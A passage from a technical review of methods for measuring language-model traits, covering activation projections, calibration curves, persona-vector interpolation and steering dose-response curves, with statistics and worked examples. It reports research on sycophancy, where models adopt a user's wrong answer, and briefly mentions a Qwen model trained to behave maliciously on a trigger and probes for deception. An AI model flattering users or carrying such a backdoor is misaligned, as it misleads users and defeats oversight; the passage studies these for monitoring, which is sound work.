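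Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, measured how much the timing matters. He gave four reasoning models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) conversations in which a user shares personal worries and then suggests a wrong answer to a science question. He kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time when asked plainly, which mostly rules out ignorance as the reason for agreeing. To find the sentences that committed a model to the user's answer, he had it finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after. If the share of correct answers dropped by at least 50 percentage points, he called the sentence a sycophantic anchor. These anchors are unrelated to the ones that fix points on a scale.

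Logistic classifiers identified these sentences with 73 to 78 percent accuracy from activations at the end of the sentence, and 55 to 68 percent from activations at the last token of the prompt, where chance is 50 percent for both. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. That seems right for the Llama-based model, which scored 55 percent from the prompt, but the other three scored at least 63 percent, so their prompts did carry some information. The test also puts the prompt activations at a disadvantage, because all the sentences in one response share a prompt and can't be distinguished by its activations.

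Some methods fall between prediction and description. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses one sycophancy label per model turn and evaluates predictions made 5 to 10 percent of the way through the turn. By then the text often already shows whether the turn is sycophantic, but there is still time to stop it.

The direction itself may also differ between prompt and response. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a sycophancy direction applied to the prompt at layer 15 closed 54.5 percent of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior. A separate response direction, applied at layer 20 while the model wrote, closed 21.0 percent. Using both closed 74.9 percent, so the two do largely different work. (The interventions differed in method as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.)

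### Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation

Ma and colleagues' Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI) is the most developed attempt so far to put an activation reading on a judge's scale. It replaces the fitted curve with a straight line between two judged points.

Ma and colleagues apply it to the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the model answers a set of open-ended questions under trait-promoting, trait-avoiding and neutral instructions. GPT-4.1-mini scores the trait-promoting and trait-avoiding responses from 0 to 100. The two average scores, *s*pos and *s*neg, are the anchors.

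The activations determine where the neutral condition lies between them. Averaging over response tokens and questions gives one mean activation for each condition, and two differences follow:

*v*p = promoting mean − avoiding mean

*v*n = neutral mean − avoiding mean

The first is the usual trait direction. The interpolation weight is the share of that distance that the neutral condition has covered:

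*w* = (*v*n · *v*p) / (*v*p · *v*p)

This is the squared-length score from the previous section with its zero moved to the trait-avoiding mean. If *w* is below 0 the method sets it to 0, and if it is above 1 the method sets it to 1. The final score is

score = *s*neg + *w*(*s*pos − *s*neg)

If a model's mean projection is 2 for trait-avoiding responses, 7 for trait-promoting responses and 3.5 for neutral responses, the weight is (3.5 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.3. With anchors of 10 and 90, the score is 10 + 0.3 × (90 − 10) = 34.

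Now suppose the judged score follows a logistic curve in *w*, with a slope of 10 and its center at 0.5, stretched slightly to pass through both anchors. At *w* = 0.3, the curve has risen only 11 percent of the way from the lower anchor to the upper one, so the score is about 19, while the straight line gives 34. At *w* = 0.7, the straight line is 15 points too low (66 instead of 81), and at 0.5 the two agree. So if the true relation is S-shaped and centered between the anchors, PVNI gives scores that are too close to the midpoint.

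Clipping prevents the method from placing a model's default behavior outside the range the two instructions produced. If the neutral responses are less neurotic than the ones written under the trait-avoiding instruction, *w* is negative, and the method reports the trait-avoiding anchor. A model that mostly ignores the instructions might have anchors of 40 and 60, and its score will then fall between them whatever its activations are.

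#### Stability

Ma and colleagues developed PVNI because questionnaire scores change with the wording of the questions. They tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B against three alternatives. Two were standard questionnaires on which the model rates itself, and in the third, the judge scored open-ended answers directly. They repeated each method with ten sets of questions, then with ten versions of the role-play wording, and compared the standard deviations of the scores.

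PVNI had the smallest standard deviation in all 30 combinations of model, trait and type of variation, but its advantage was only sometimes large. When the questions changed, Qwen's judged extraversion score had a standard deviation of 15.3 points, compared with 2.5 for its PVNI score. For Mistral, the figures were 24.9 and 5.9. Qwen's agreeableness scores hardly varied under either method, with standard deviations of 0.69 and 0.68.

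Part of this stability comes from the method itself, because the score is a weighted average of two anchors and averaging reduces noise. If each anchor varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 and *w* stays at 0.3, the score has a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.76. Strong instructions probably also push the anchors toward the ends of the scale, where scores have less room to vary. Stability can't be the only test, because a method that always returned 50 would have no variance.

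#### Agreement with judged scores

The obvious test is to have the judge score the neutral responses as well and see whether PVNI gets the same answer. Ma and colleagues don't report one. Their algorithm collects the neutral responses but sends only the other two sets to the judge. They do print PVNI scores next to judged scores from the open-ended method, without testing how well the two agree. These are the averages over the ten question sets:

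| Trait | Qwen: judged | Qwen: PVNI | Llama: judged | Llama: PVNI | Mistral: judged | Mistral: PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 | 83.6 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 75.2 | 90.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 90.5 | 87.6 | 97.7 | 86.6 | 92.4 | 90.8 |
| Extraversion | 58.8 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 93.3 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| Neuroticism | 28.8 | 36.5 | 12.1 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 35.2 |

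PVNI and the judged scores differ by 9 points on average and by 23 at most. In all three models, PVNI is higher than the judged score for neuroticism, where judged scores are low, and lower for conscientiousness, where they are high. A straight line drawn through an S-shaped relation would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations, such as a neutral condition that lies off the line between the two extremes.

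Extraversion is a more worrying case for comparing models. Qwen has the highest judged score and Mistral the lowest, but the two swap places under PVNI. An S-shaped curve centered halfway between the anchors can't explain this, because it would put each model on the same side of the midpoint as the line does. The judged averages are noisy here, but the reversal also appears when the role-play wording varies instead of the questions.

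Neither column is ground truth, because the judged scores may not come from the same neutral responses and the judge makes mistakes. Ma and colleagues mainly claim lower variance across prompts, not absolute calibration, and suggest more anchors or a nonlinear curve as an extension. Judging the neutral responses would supply a third anchor and take no more work than one of the existing two.

### How well do projections predict behavior?

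The most quoted figures are the *R*² values that Karny and colleagues reported in *Neural Transparency*. *R*² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another explains. It was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity; 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement; and 0.34 for hallucination.

Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write system prompts asking for each trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level, and regressed the projection at the end of the prompt on the level requested. A high *R*² therefore means that the projection tracks how strongly a prompt asks for a trait. It doesn't measure how well the projection predicts behavior, because the regression didn't require any responses from the chatbot, and a model may not do what a prompt asks.

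The figures are also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer with the best average *R*² on the same prompts. With only 25 prompts per trait, the usual 95 percent interval for an *R*² of 0.56 runs from about 0.25 to 0.78.

Duszenko's regressions use activations to predict something closer to behavior: how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the user's wrong one. He measured this at the end of each sentence as the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Linear regression explained between 14 percent of the variation (in Falcon-H1R-7B) and 46 percent (in the Llama-based model), while a small neural network explained 48 to 74 percent. Linear regression can choose whatever direction fits best, so an existing trait direction would probably do no better. A nonlinear calibration curve wouldn't necessarily match the neural network either, since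 the curve uses a single projection and the network may be combining several directions.

#### Confounding by prompt type

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares projections with judged trait scores from the same model, a Qwen2.5-14B trained to behave maliciously when the prompt contains a trigger and normally otherwise. The paper plots the response-averaged projection on an "evil" direction against the judge's score and reports a clear monotonic relationship. But the plot combines responses to prompts with and without the trigger, which form one group that is high on both measures and another that is near the baseline on both. Two such groups will always produce a rising trend, even if the projection doesn't predict the score within either group. The paper gives no correlation for either group alone.

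Suppose factual questions have readings around 2 and a sycophancy rate of 10 percent, while requests for feedback have readings around 6 and a rate of 50 percent. Within each type, the reading has no relation to the behavior. A logistic curve fitted to both groups still has a slope of 0.55, so it predicts a rate of 75 percent for a feedback request with a reading of 8, when the true rate is 50 percent. An overall check of predicted against observed rates wouldn't reveal this error, because it cancels out on average as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

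Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found something like this in real data. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioral economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fallen stock they haven't sold, and less after a loss they have settled. They built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of prompts, each pair describing an outcome once as settled and once as still open. The direction is for a feature of the situation, not a trait, but they computed it the same way, as a mean difference.

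The direction tracked the situation well, with a higher projection for the settled version in 91 percent of 756 new pairs. Walsh and Barkett then asked the model to choose its next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a level of risk, from 1 to 5. Across all these prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84.44 francs larger (*p* < 0.00001). On its own, this result would look like strong evidence that the projection predicts behavior.

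They then controlled for prompt features, including the topic, the sum of money involved, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, which model had written the prompt, and which half of the pair it was. The 84.44 francs fell to 5.21, which is not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.776). The association with the risk rating, initially only 0.136 points, hardly changed but also lost significance (*p* = 0.053).

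If the settled-or-open distinction affects wagers through the model's representation of it, controlling for which half of the pair a prompt belongs to removes part of the effect being studied. Comparing prompts within pairs helps avoid this. For each pair, Walsh and Barkett took the difference in projection between the two versions and the difference in the wager. The correlation between these differences was 0.072, and the same comparison for the risk rating gave 0.001. With at most 324 pairs, the interval for the wager correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, so even at its upper end the projection would explain only about 3 percent of the variation in wagers. An on-off effect is still possible, in which the model detects that an outcome is settled but the strength of the signal makes no difference. However, steering along the direction didn't reliably change the wagers either.

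The study covers one small model and one layer, and the behavior is a numerical answer, which may depend heavily on which round numbers the model tends to give. Sycophancy projections might therefore pass the same test. Still, the study shows that a raw association with a tiny *p*-value can come almost entirely from differences between prompts. Researchers who fit calibration curves can check for this by giving each prompt type its own intercept and seeing whether the slope remains, or by fitting the curve without one prompt type and testing it on that type.

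### Narrow ranges and readings beyond them

Correlations also depend on how widely the prompts spread the readings. If a set of prompts gives readings whose standard deviation is *u* times that of another set, and the underlying straight-line relation and scatter are the same, a correlation of *r* becomes

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.6, halving the spread lowers the correlation to 0.35 and *R*² from 0.36 to 0.12. Doubling the spread raises the correlation to 0.83 and *R*² to 0.69. So a model whose readings vary less on the shared prompts will seem to have a worse trait direction even if its slope is just as steep. Another reason for Karny and colleagues' high values may be that their prompts ran from the lowest level of a trait to the highest, probably a wider range than ordinary users' prompts cover.

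The behavior's range can be restricted too. Where Lu and colleagues found harmful responses only 0.5 percent of the time, 1,000 responses would contain about five, too few to fit a slope. Traits that a model shows by default have the opposite problem. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that both models it examined showed traits related to acting as an agent by default. If nearly every response shows the trait, the calibration curve is flat near the top, which could mean either that the direction is poor or that the trait varied too little to predict.

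Outside the range of the calibration data, the two kinds of curve make different predictions. Suppose a model's judged responses have readings from 10 to 40, and the logistic fit has a slope of 0.1 and a midpoint of 30. For a reading of 60, the logistic curve predicts 95 percent. Isotonic regression has no formula to extend, so a common choice is to use the value at the nearest boundary, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) does in its experiments. Here that is the value at 40, which would be about 73 percent. The two curves may fit the data equally well, so the 22-point difference comes only from the assumptions used to extend them. It's more honest to report such readings as out of range.

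The same applies when researchers use the curves to link two models. If the shared prompts produce rates between 10 and 60 percent in model A and between 1 and 10 percent in model B, the two ranges meet only at 10 percent. Finding the reading in B that matches a 40 percent rate in A would require extrapolating B's curve.

### New prompts and new personas

Researchers would like to fit a curve once and use it on prompts nobody has judged. This works only if both the direction and the curve remain valid on the new prompts.

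Walsh and Barkett's direction separated settled from open versions less well on prompts that asked for a wager than on new prompts written like the training ones. The average gap in projection fell from 413 to 137, and the share of pairs in the right order fell from 91 to 81 percent. A curve fitted on the training-style prompts would be wrong for the wager prompts even if the projection did drive behavior, because the same change of situation moved the projection only a third as far.

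Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained logistic classifiers to detect sycophancy and deception from a model's activations, mainly in Llama 3.2-3B. They used five datasets for each trait, training each classifier on one dataset and testing it on the others. Classifiers trained on raw activations often did worse on other datasets than on their own. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and classifiers transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Responses that people call sycophantic may therefore involve more than one thing inside the model. If so, a single curve for "sycophancy" would mix them.

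To address this, they had the model answer questions as sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and as opposites, such as a critic and a skeptic, and kept only the three main axes along which these personas differed. Classifiers that used only the projections onto these axes transferred better between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where raw activations had done badly, but they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. This pattern makes sense because the sycophancy training sets had only 84 to 160 examples, and a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily pick up quirks of one dataset.

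Like Sadeghi and Becker, Mahadik and Skapars measured only how well the scores ranked the responses, which isn't enough for a calibration curve. If a new topic moved the midpoint of a model's curve from 6 to 8, with a slope of 1, the ranking would not change, but a score of 6 would correspond to a behavior rate of 12 percent instead of 50.

Their datasets also contained equal numbers of sycophantic and other responses, which is common when training classifiers but makes the predicted probabilities wrong for ordinary use. If only 10 percent of responses are sycophantic in ordinary use, a curve fitted to balanced data overstates the odds by a factor of nine, so a response it puts at 50 percent has a 10 percent chance of being sycophantic. Researchers can correct this by subtracting log 9 ≈ 2.2 from the log-odds, provided that sycophantic responses have the same distribution of readings in the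 dataset as in ordinary use, and that the other responses do too. But they need to know the 10 percent rate first, which is what they were trying to estimate.

A trait's direction can also vary with the persona a model has adopted. Researchers normally build trait directions while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* rebuilt them while prompts had the model playing other characters, and found that the direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between characters. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they accompanied differences in how well the directions worked for detecting the trait and for steering.

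If the direction under a persona has a cosine of 0.6 with the default direction, a move of 5 units along it measures as only 3 units on the default direction. With a slope of 1, the curve would predict a rise of 3 in the log-odds of the behavior when the actual rise was 5. According to the paper, directions may work least well far from the default assistant, where monitoring is most needed.

When a model rarely shows a trait, the easiest way to get enough cases for a curve is to give it a role that brings the trait out, as Lu and colleagues did with harmful characters. But the role may change the direction and the curve, and then the calibration describes the character rather than the assistant most people use. Milder prompts avoid this problem but need many more responses. Researchers who use roles should at least fit the curve with and without them and check whether the slopes agree.

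### What the projection adds once behavior is known

On the prompts used to fit a calibration curve, the calibrated rate equals the behavior rate, so it is no more informative. In the isotonic example, the judge marked 66 of 200 responses, or 33 percent. Pooling the two bands replaced rates of 20 and 15 percent with 17.5 percent for both, which left the average at 33 percent. Logistic curves fitted by maximum likelihood also preserve the average. Researchers who only want to know which of two models is more sycophantic on a shared prompt set therefore need only the judge's labels.

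Projections can help estimate a behavior rate when there are many more responses than labels. Suppose a judge labels 200 responses and researchers compute projections for 20,000. They can use the curve to predict the rate in the large set, then use the 200 labels to correct the predictions' average error. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the labels and the rate is 10 percent, the standard error falls from 2.1 to 1.8 points, about the same gain as labeling 65 more responses. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 1.3 points. PPI++ works in much the same way. The projections may be worth computing when people provide the labels, but with a cheap judge it is usually simpler to label more responses.

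For finished text, projections should be compared with methods that read the text itself. Duszenko compared his activation classifiers with one that used only word frequencies. The activation classifiers were 15.2 points more accurate in the Llama-based model and 2.9 points more accurate in the smaller Qwen-based one. The two methods were about even in the larger Qwen-based model, and word frequencies were 8.7 points more accurate in Falcon-H1R-7B. Falcon is a hybrid that also carries information outside the residual stream, and Duszenko suspects that the sycophancy signal is there. A language model that reads the whole response would presumably be more accurate than word frequencies, so the 15-point advantage may shrink against such a judge.

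Projections are most useful before the model responds, when a judge has nothing to read. A projection at the end of the prompt takes one pass through the model, while estimating the prompt's behavior rate could take dozens of judged responses. Someone designing a chatbot could try a hundred versions of its instructions this way and have a judge check only the few that look best or worst. This requires a curve fitted to projections from the same position in the prompt and to judged behavior, which *Neural Transparency* didn't do.

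## Steering dose–response curves within one model

A steering sweep tests whether changing the projection changes the behavior. A calibration curve can't show this because it describes only unsteered responses. Researchers choose a model, a layer, a trait direction and a prompt set, then generate responses at a series of steering doses, including zero. A judge scores the responses at each dose, and plotting the behavior rate against the dose gives a dose–response curve.

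### Four constants

Pharmacologists usually summarize such a curve with four constants, and *Robust dose-response curve estimation applied to high content screening data analysis* describes this as the most common form in drug discovery. For steering, the formula is

*R*(α) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + exp(−*k*(α − α₅₀)))

*R*(α) is the behavior rate at dose α. The lower plateau *L* is the rate the curve approaches at very low doses, and the upper plateau *U* is the rate it approaches at high ones. The slope *k* sets how quickly the curve climbs between them. The midpoint dose α₅₀, which pharmacologists call the EC50, is the dose where the rate is halfway between the plateaus. If the plateaus are 10 and 60 percent, for example, the rate at α₅₀ is 35 percent, not 50.

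Drug researchers normally use the logarithm of the dose, as in *No inflammatory effects after acute inhalation of barium sulfate particles*, a toxicology study. On a logarithmic scale, a dose of zero is infinitely far to the left, so the untreated state is the lower plateau. The formula above uses the dose itself because steering doses can be negative, pushing the model away from the trait. The unsteered model is therefore one point on the curve, and the lower plateau may be well below the model's rate at zero dose.

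### Potency and efficacy

Potency is how small a dose can produce a given effect, and efficacy is how large the effect can get. Suppose researchers add the same sycophancy direction at layer 12 in one sweep and at layer 20 in another. Both curves have a lower plateau of 5 percent and a slope of 2. The midpoint is 2 at layer 12 and 4 at layer 20, and the upper plateaus are 40 and 95 percent. At a dose of 3, the sycophancy rate is 36 percent for layer 12 and 16 percent for layer 20. At a dose of 6, the rates are 40 and 93 percent. Steering at layer 12 is more potent but has lower efficacy, so a comparison at a single dose could favor either layer.

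Real traits differ in both respects. *PERSONA* steered a model at four doses and had GPT-4.1-mini score the responses from 0 to 100. These are four of its ten traits:

| Trait | Dose −1 | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | – | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Carelessness and nervousness end up at almost the same score, but carelessness gets most of the way there by a dose of 1. Doses are multiples of each trait's own mean-difference vector, so carelessness may rise faster because its vector is longer, rather than because the model is more sensitive to it. Self-interest is still rising slowly at the highest dose, so its upper plateau is unknown. Calmness has no room to rise, but a negative dose lowers it by 41 points.

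Four doses are too few to test the shape of a curve with four parameters. If nervousness followed a logistic curve between 0 and 100, each unit of dose would add the same amount to the log-odds. Instead, the three steps between doses add about 0.7, 1.7 and 3.6. For carelessness, the increases shrink rather than grow, with 5.2 and 1.6 for the two available steps. Plateaus other than 0 and 100 might explain part of this, but checking would require more doses.

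A curve averaged over prompts can also hide responses that move in the wrong direction. Braun found that behaviors with less consistent activation differences are harder to steer and have more samples that move the wrong way. A low upper plateau might therefore mean that steering has little effect on any prompt, or that it raises the trait on most prompts and lowers it on the rest. Plotting a separate curve for each group of prompts would distinguish these cases.

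### A simplified model of steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved the S-shaped curve for a model far simpler than a transformer. In this model, each context has its own freely adjustable vector, and a single shared matrix converts these vectors into logits. Every token has two possible probabilities, a higher one after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all others.

The trait direction is the usual mean difference between contexts with and without the target concept. Because logits depend linearly on the vector, the effect of steering on a token *z* comes down to one number:

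*M*(*z*) = average log-probability of *z* in target contexts − average log-probability of *z* in the other contexts

Steering with dose α multiplies each token *z*'s original probability by exp(α*M*(*z*)), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. *M*(*z*) is positive if *z* is in the target concept and zero or negative otherwise.

Here is an invented example. After neutral prompts, the model's next word is "brilliant" 1 percent of the time, "nice" 4 percent of the time and something unflattering 95 percent of the time. After flattering prompts, the figures are 14, 20 and 66 percent. *M* is then log(14/1) = 2.64 for "brilliant", log(20/4) = 1.61 for "nice" and log(66/95) = −0.36 for the rest, treated as a single token. Steering on a neutral prompt gives these probabilities:

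| Dose | "brilliant" | "nice" | Both flattering words | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 34% | 66% |
| 2 | 57% | 29% | 87% | 13% |
| 3 | 84% | 15% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

#### Why the total is S-shaped

Let *F* be the total probability of the target concept's tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that its log-odds rise at the rate

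d/dα log(*F* / (1 − *F*)) = average *M* of target tokens − average *M* of other tokens

Both averages weight the tokens by their current probabilities. If the gap between them were constant, the log-odds would be a straight line and *F* would be exactly logistic. In the example the gap grows from 2.2 at zero dose toward 3.0 at high doses, because "brilliant" gradually replaces "nice". The curve is therefore nearly logistic but slightly steeper toward the top. Adding up the gap from zero to α gives a function ν(α), and the total is

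*F*(α) = ½ (1 + tanh((*r* + ν(α)) / 2))

where *r* is the log-odds of the concept without steering. This is the precise form of the tanh result. Both *r* and ν depend on the context, so each prompt has its own starting point and its own stretching of the dose axis. In the example, a neutral prompt reaches 50 percent at a dose of about 1.3. A flattering prompt starts at 34 percent, where the neutral one is after a dose of 1, so it needs only about 0.3.

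#### Why single words rise and fall

The total always rises with the dose, but the probabilities of most individual tokens don't. In the example, "nice" climbs from 4 percent to a peak of about 31 percent near a dose of 1.7, then falls to 6 percent by a dose of 4. A token's probability grows only while its *M* is above the average across all tokens, weighted by probability. That average rises with the dose as probability shifts toward tokens with high *M*, and it eventually exceeds the *M* of every token except those with the highest value. Tokens outside the target concept have lower *M*, so they peak earlier.

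Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful middle range of doses, where the concept appears often but the wording still varies. At a dose of 4 in the example, nearly every word is flattering, but the same word appears 94 percent of the time. A judge who looks only for flattery would give this text the highest score despite the repetition.

#### What steering costs

They measure the cost by cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in ordinary text. For small doses the increase is about

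½ Var(*M*) α²

where Var(*M*) is the variance of *M* over the tokens the model would ordinarily produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and any small move away from a minimum costs little at first. Halving a small dose therefore halves its effect on the log-odds, roughly, but cuts its cost to a quarter.

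The formula is accurate only at doses near zero. On the neutral prompts in the example, it estimates that steering worsens prediction by 0.12 at a dose of 1 and 0.47 at a dose of 2, while the exact figures are 0.26 and 1.74. It measures only how much worse the model becomes overall at predicting ordinary text, so it can't show whether a particular steered response is a bad answer.

#### Very large doses

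At extreme doses, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest *M*. In a real transformer, normalization makes the output depend only on the steering vector at such doses. It bounds the outputs of later components, so a large enough steering vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The final normalization then rescales the sum to a standard length, so the cross-entropy levels off.

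In the simplified model, the target concept's rate always approaches 100 percent as the dose increases, but in a transformer, the upper plateau may be lower. The rate at extreme doses depends on which words the steering vector favors by itself and on whether the judge counts them as the trait.

### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families and a one-layer model of their own. The models had between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. They steered toward twelve concepts, including sycophancy, evil, joy, lying and mathematics, and derived each direction from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not.

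The predictions about single tokens and cross-entropy matched the results well. Of the tokens most likely at a very high dose, most rose and fell in probability as the dose increased to that level, and a few rose throughout. For sycophancy, the likely words at that dose included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and flat at large doses in either direction.

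To estimate how often the concept appeared in whole responses, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose and had Gemma 3 12B label each one yes or no. This gave 384 labels per dose. If labels for two completions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 23, and the estimated rate has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Since every dose uses the same prompts, much of this error should shift the whole curve rather than distort its shape.

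Most curves were S-shaped, though the appendix describes the prediction more cautiously than the main text does, as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, results for Llama 2 were less consistent than for the other models, and curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely next token over a range of doses, and the responses degenerated before the concept could appear.

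The judge caused another departure from the predicted curve. As Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the rate of responses judged evil rose, dipped and then rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly accepted as evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of gloomy but harmless text, removed most of it. The researchers changed the prompt after seeing the odd curve, so the improved shape is only weak evidence for the theory. The change does show that a judge's false positives can distort a dose–response curve.

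The original instructions also told the judge to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. This suits a theory about token probabilities, but it makes the curves a poor guide to the dose at which a model starts to behave sycophantically, because a string of compliments unrelated to the user's question would count.

### Setting a coherence limit

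A usable dose–response curve includes only doses at which the model still writes coherent text. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to simply acknowledge what users had shared when they weren't asking for feedback. On 60 such prompts, the model did so 65 percent of the time without steering, 82 percent at a dose of half the layer's average activation norm, and 98 percent at a dose equal to the norm. At one and a half times the norm, the responses stopped making sense, and the paper excluded that dose.

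The paper excluded garbled replies because the scoring rule could have counted them as successes. The rule searched for words that offer feedback or help, and a garbled reply probably contains none. To filter them out, the paper first checked that each reply was long enough and not too repetitive. These checks take little compute and don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they miss fluent text that has nothing to do with the question.

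The doses that work best are often close to those that make the output incoherent. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model between calm and stormy prose. High doses at middle layers changed the style most but also lowered a judge's coherence scores. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered responses, compared with about 88 for responses prompted to show the same behaviors. In the Nan-Shan study, turning calm prose stormy was also easier than the reverse, so each direction needs its own sweep.

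Researchers can set the dose limit before the sweep, for example as the highest dose at which average coherence stays within 10 points of the unsteered model's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly suggest finding the dose at which the model clearly degenerates, then searching lower doses for the one that brings out the concept most strongly with an acceptable loss of quality. Dropping individual incoherent responses is riskier, because the remaining responses at high doses may come mainly from prompts on which steering had little effect.

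A coherence limit can leave the midpoint undetermined. Suppose the limit is a dose of 3, and the rates at doses 0 to 3 are about 2, 5, 12 and 27 percent. A curve with an upper plateau of 100 percent and a midpoint of 4 fits these rates to within a percentage point, but so does one with a plateau of 60 percent and a midpoint of 3.2. Distinguishing the two would require higher doses, at which the text no longer makes sense.

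Laboratory scientists have the same problem when a response hasn't leveled off by the highest concentration they test. *Structure-Affinity Correlations and Separable Optical Activity in Carbon Nanotube Protein Coronas*, a study of how proteins attach to carbon nanotubes, reports the midpoint as an estimate only if it falls within the tested range. If the fitted midpoint is higher, the study reports a lower bound, and if there is no significant response, it fits no curve. This rule would work for steering, with the tested range ending at the coherence limit. The highest rate reached within that limit is always worth reporting, because it doesn't depend on guessing the upper plateau.

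### Random directions as controls

A curve can rise even if the trait direction is unrelated to the trait, because a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model. A disrupted model may make up facts, ignore the user or sound curt, and a judge could reasonably score these responses as hallucination, apathy or impoliteness.

The standard control is to repeat the sweep with random directions at the same doses. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) matched the size of the random steering vector to the real one at every token position, although it measured how the steering carried through to later layers rather than any trait. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the trait direction, so steering along it barely changes the projection onto the trait direction. If steering toward hallucination raises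 the rate from 10 to 60 percent and random steering of the same size raises it to 35 percent, half of the 50-point increase is specific to the direction.

Several random directions are better than one, since a single direction might be unusually harmless or harmful. Even several may be too weak a control, because most random directions don't resemble anything the model normally computes. A stricter control is the mean difference recomputed after shuffling the labels of the trait-showing and trait-avoiding responses, then rescaled to the original length. This direction is built from real activations but should carry little information about the trait.

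### Traits that have no midpoint

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* is the broadest test of which traits respond to steering. It covers 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with doses from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 at several layers. gpt-oss-20b also served as the judge and scored the responses from 0 to 100. The paper calls a trait natural if its unsteered score is at least 70 and the largest dose adds no more than 10 points. It calls a trait steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains less than 10 points, or if the model doesn't produce usable examples for it.

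| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: natural | Qwen3-8B: steerable | Qwen3-8B: intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | gpt-oss-20b: steerable | gpt-oss-20b: intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (53) | 24 | 28 | 1 | 29 | 18 | 6 |

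Both models show the agentic traits, which include being resourceful and goal-oriented, by default. Steering worked best on exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hyperbole gained the most in both models, rising 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss, and sycophancy rose 33 points in gpt-oss.

The labels are coarser than dose–response curves. They depend on the scores at the lowest and highest doses, averaged over layers, so a trait that rises at a dose of 1.5 and collapses by 2.5 could appear unresponsive. Moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changes the labels of up to ten traits per model. The paper lists the lack of random-direction controls as a limitation, so part of some gains, perhaps especially for hallucination, may come from general disruption. The judge is also one of the two models tested. Its curves resembled those from GPT-4.1-mini on three traits in a third model, which is reassuring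 but doesn't show how it scores its own responses.

A trait that is already near its ceiling has no upward midpoint. Fitting the formula to scores of 96.1, 96.6 and 95.5 can still return a number, but that number reflects noise. Steering further toward the trait can even lower its score. In gpt-oss, steering toward humor lowered the humor score by 27 points on average, possibly because it disrupted responses that were already funny. Researchers can instead use negative doses to find the midpoint for suppressing the trait, or choose prompts on which the trait is less common. Either approach gives a real midpoint, but not for increasing the trait on the original prompts.

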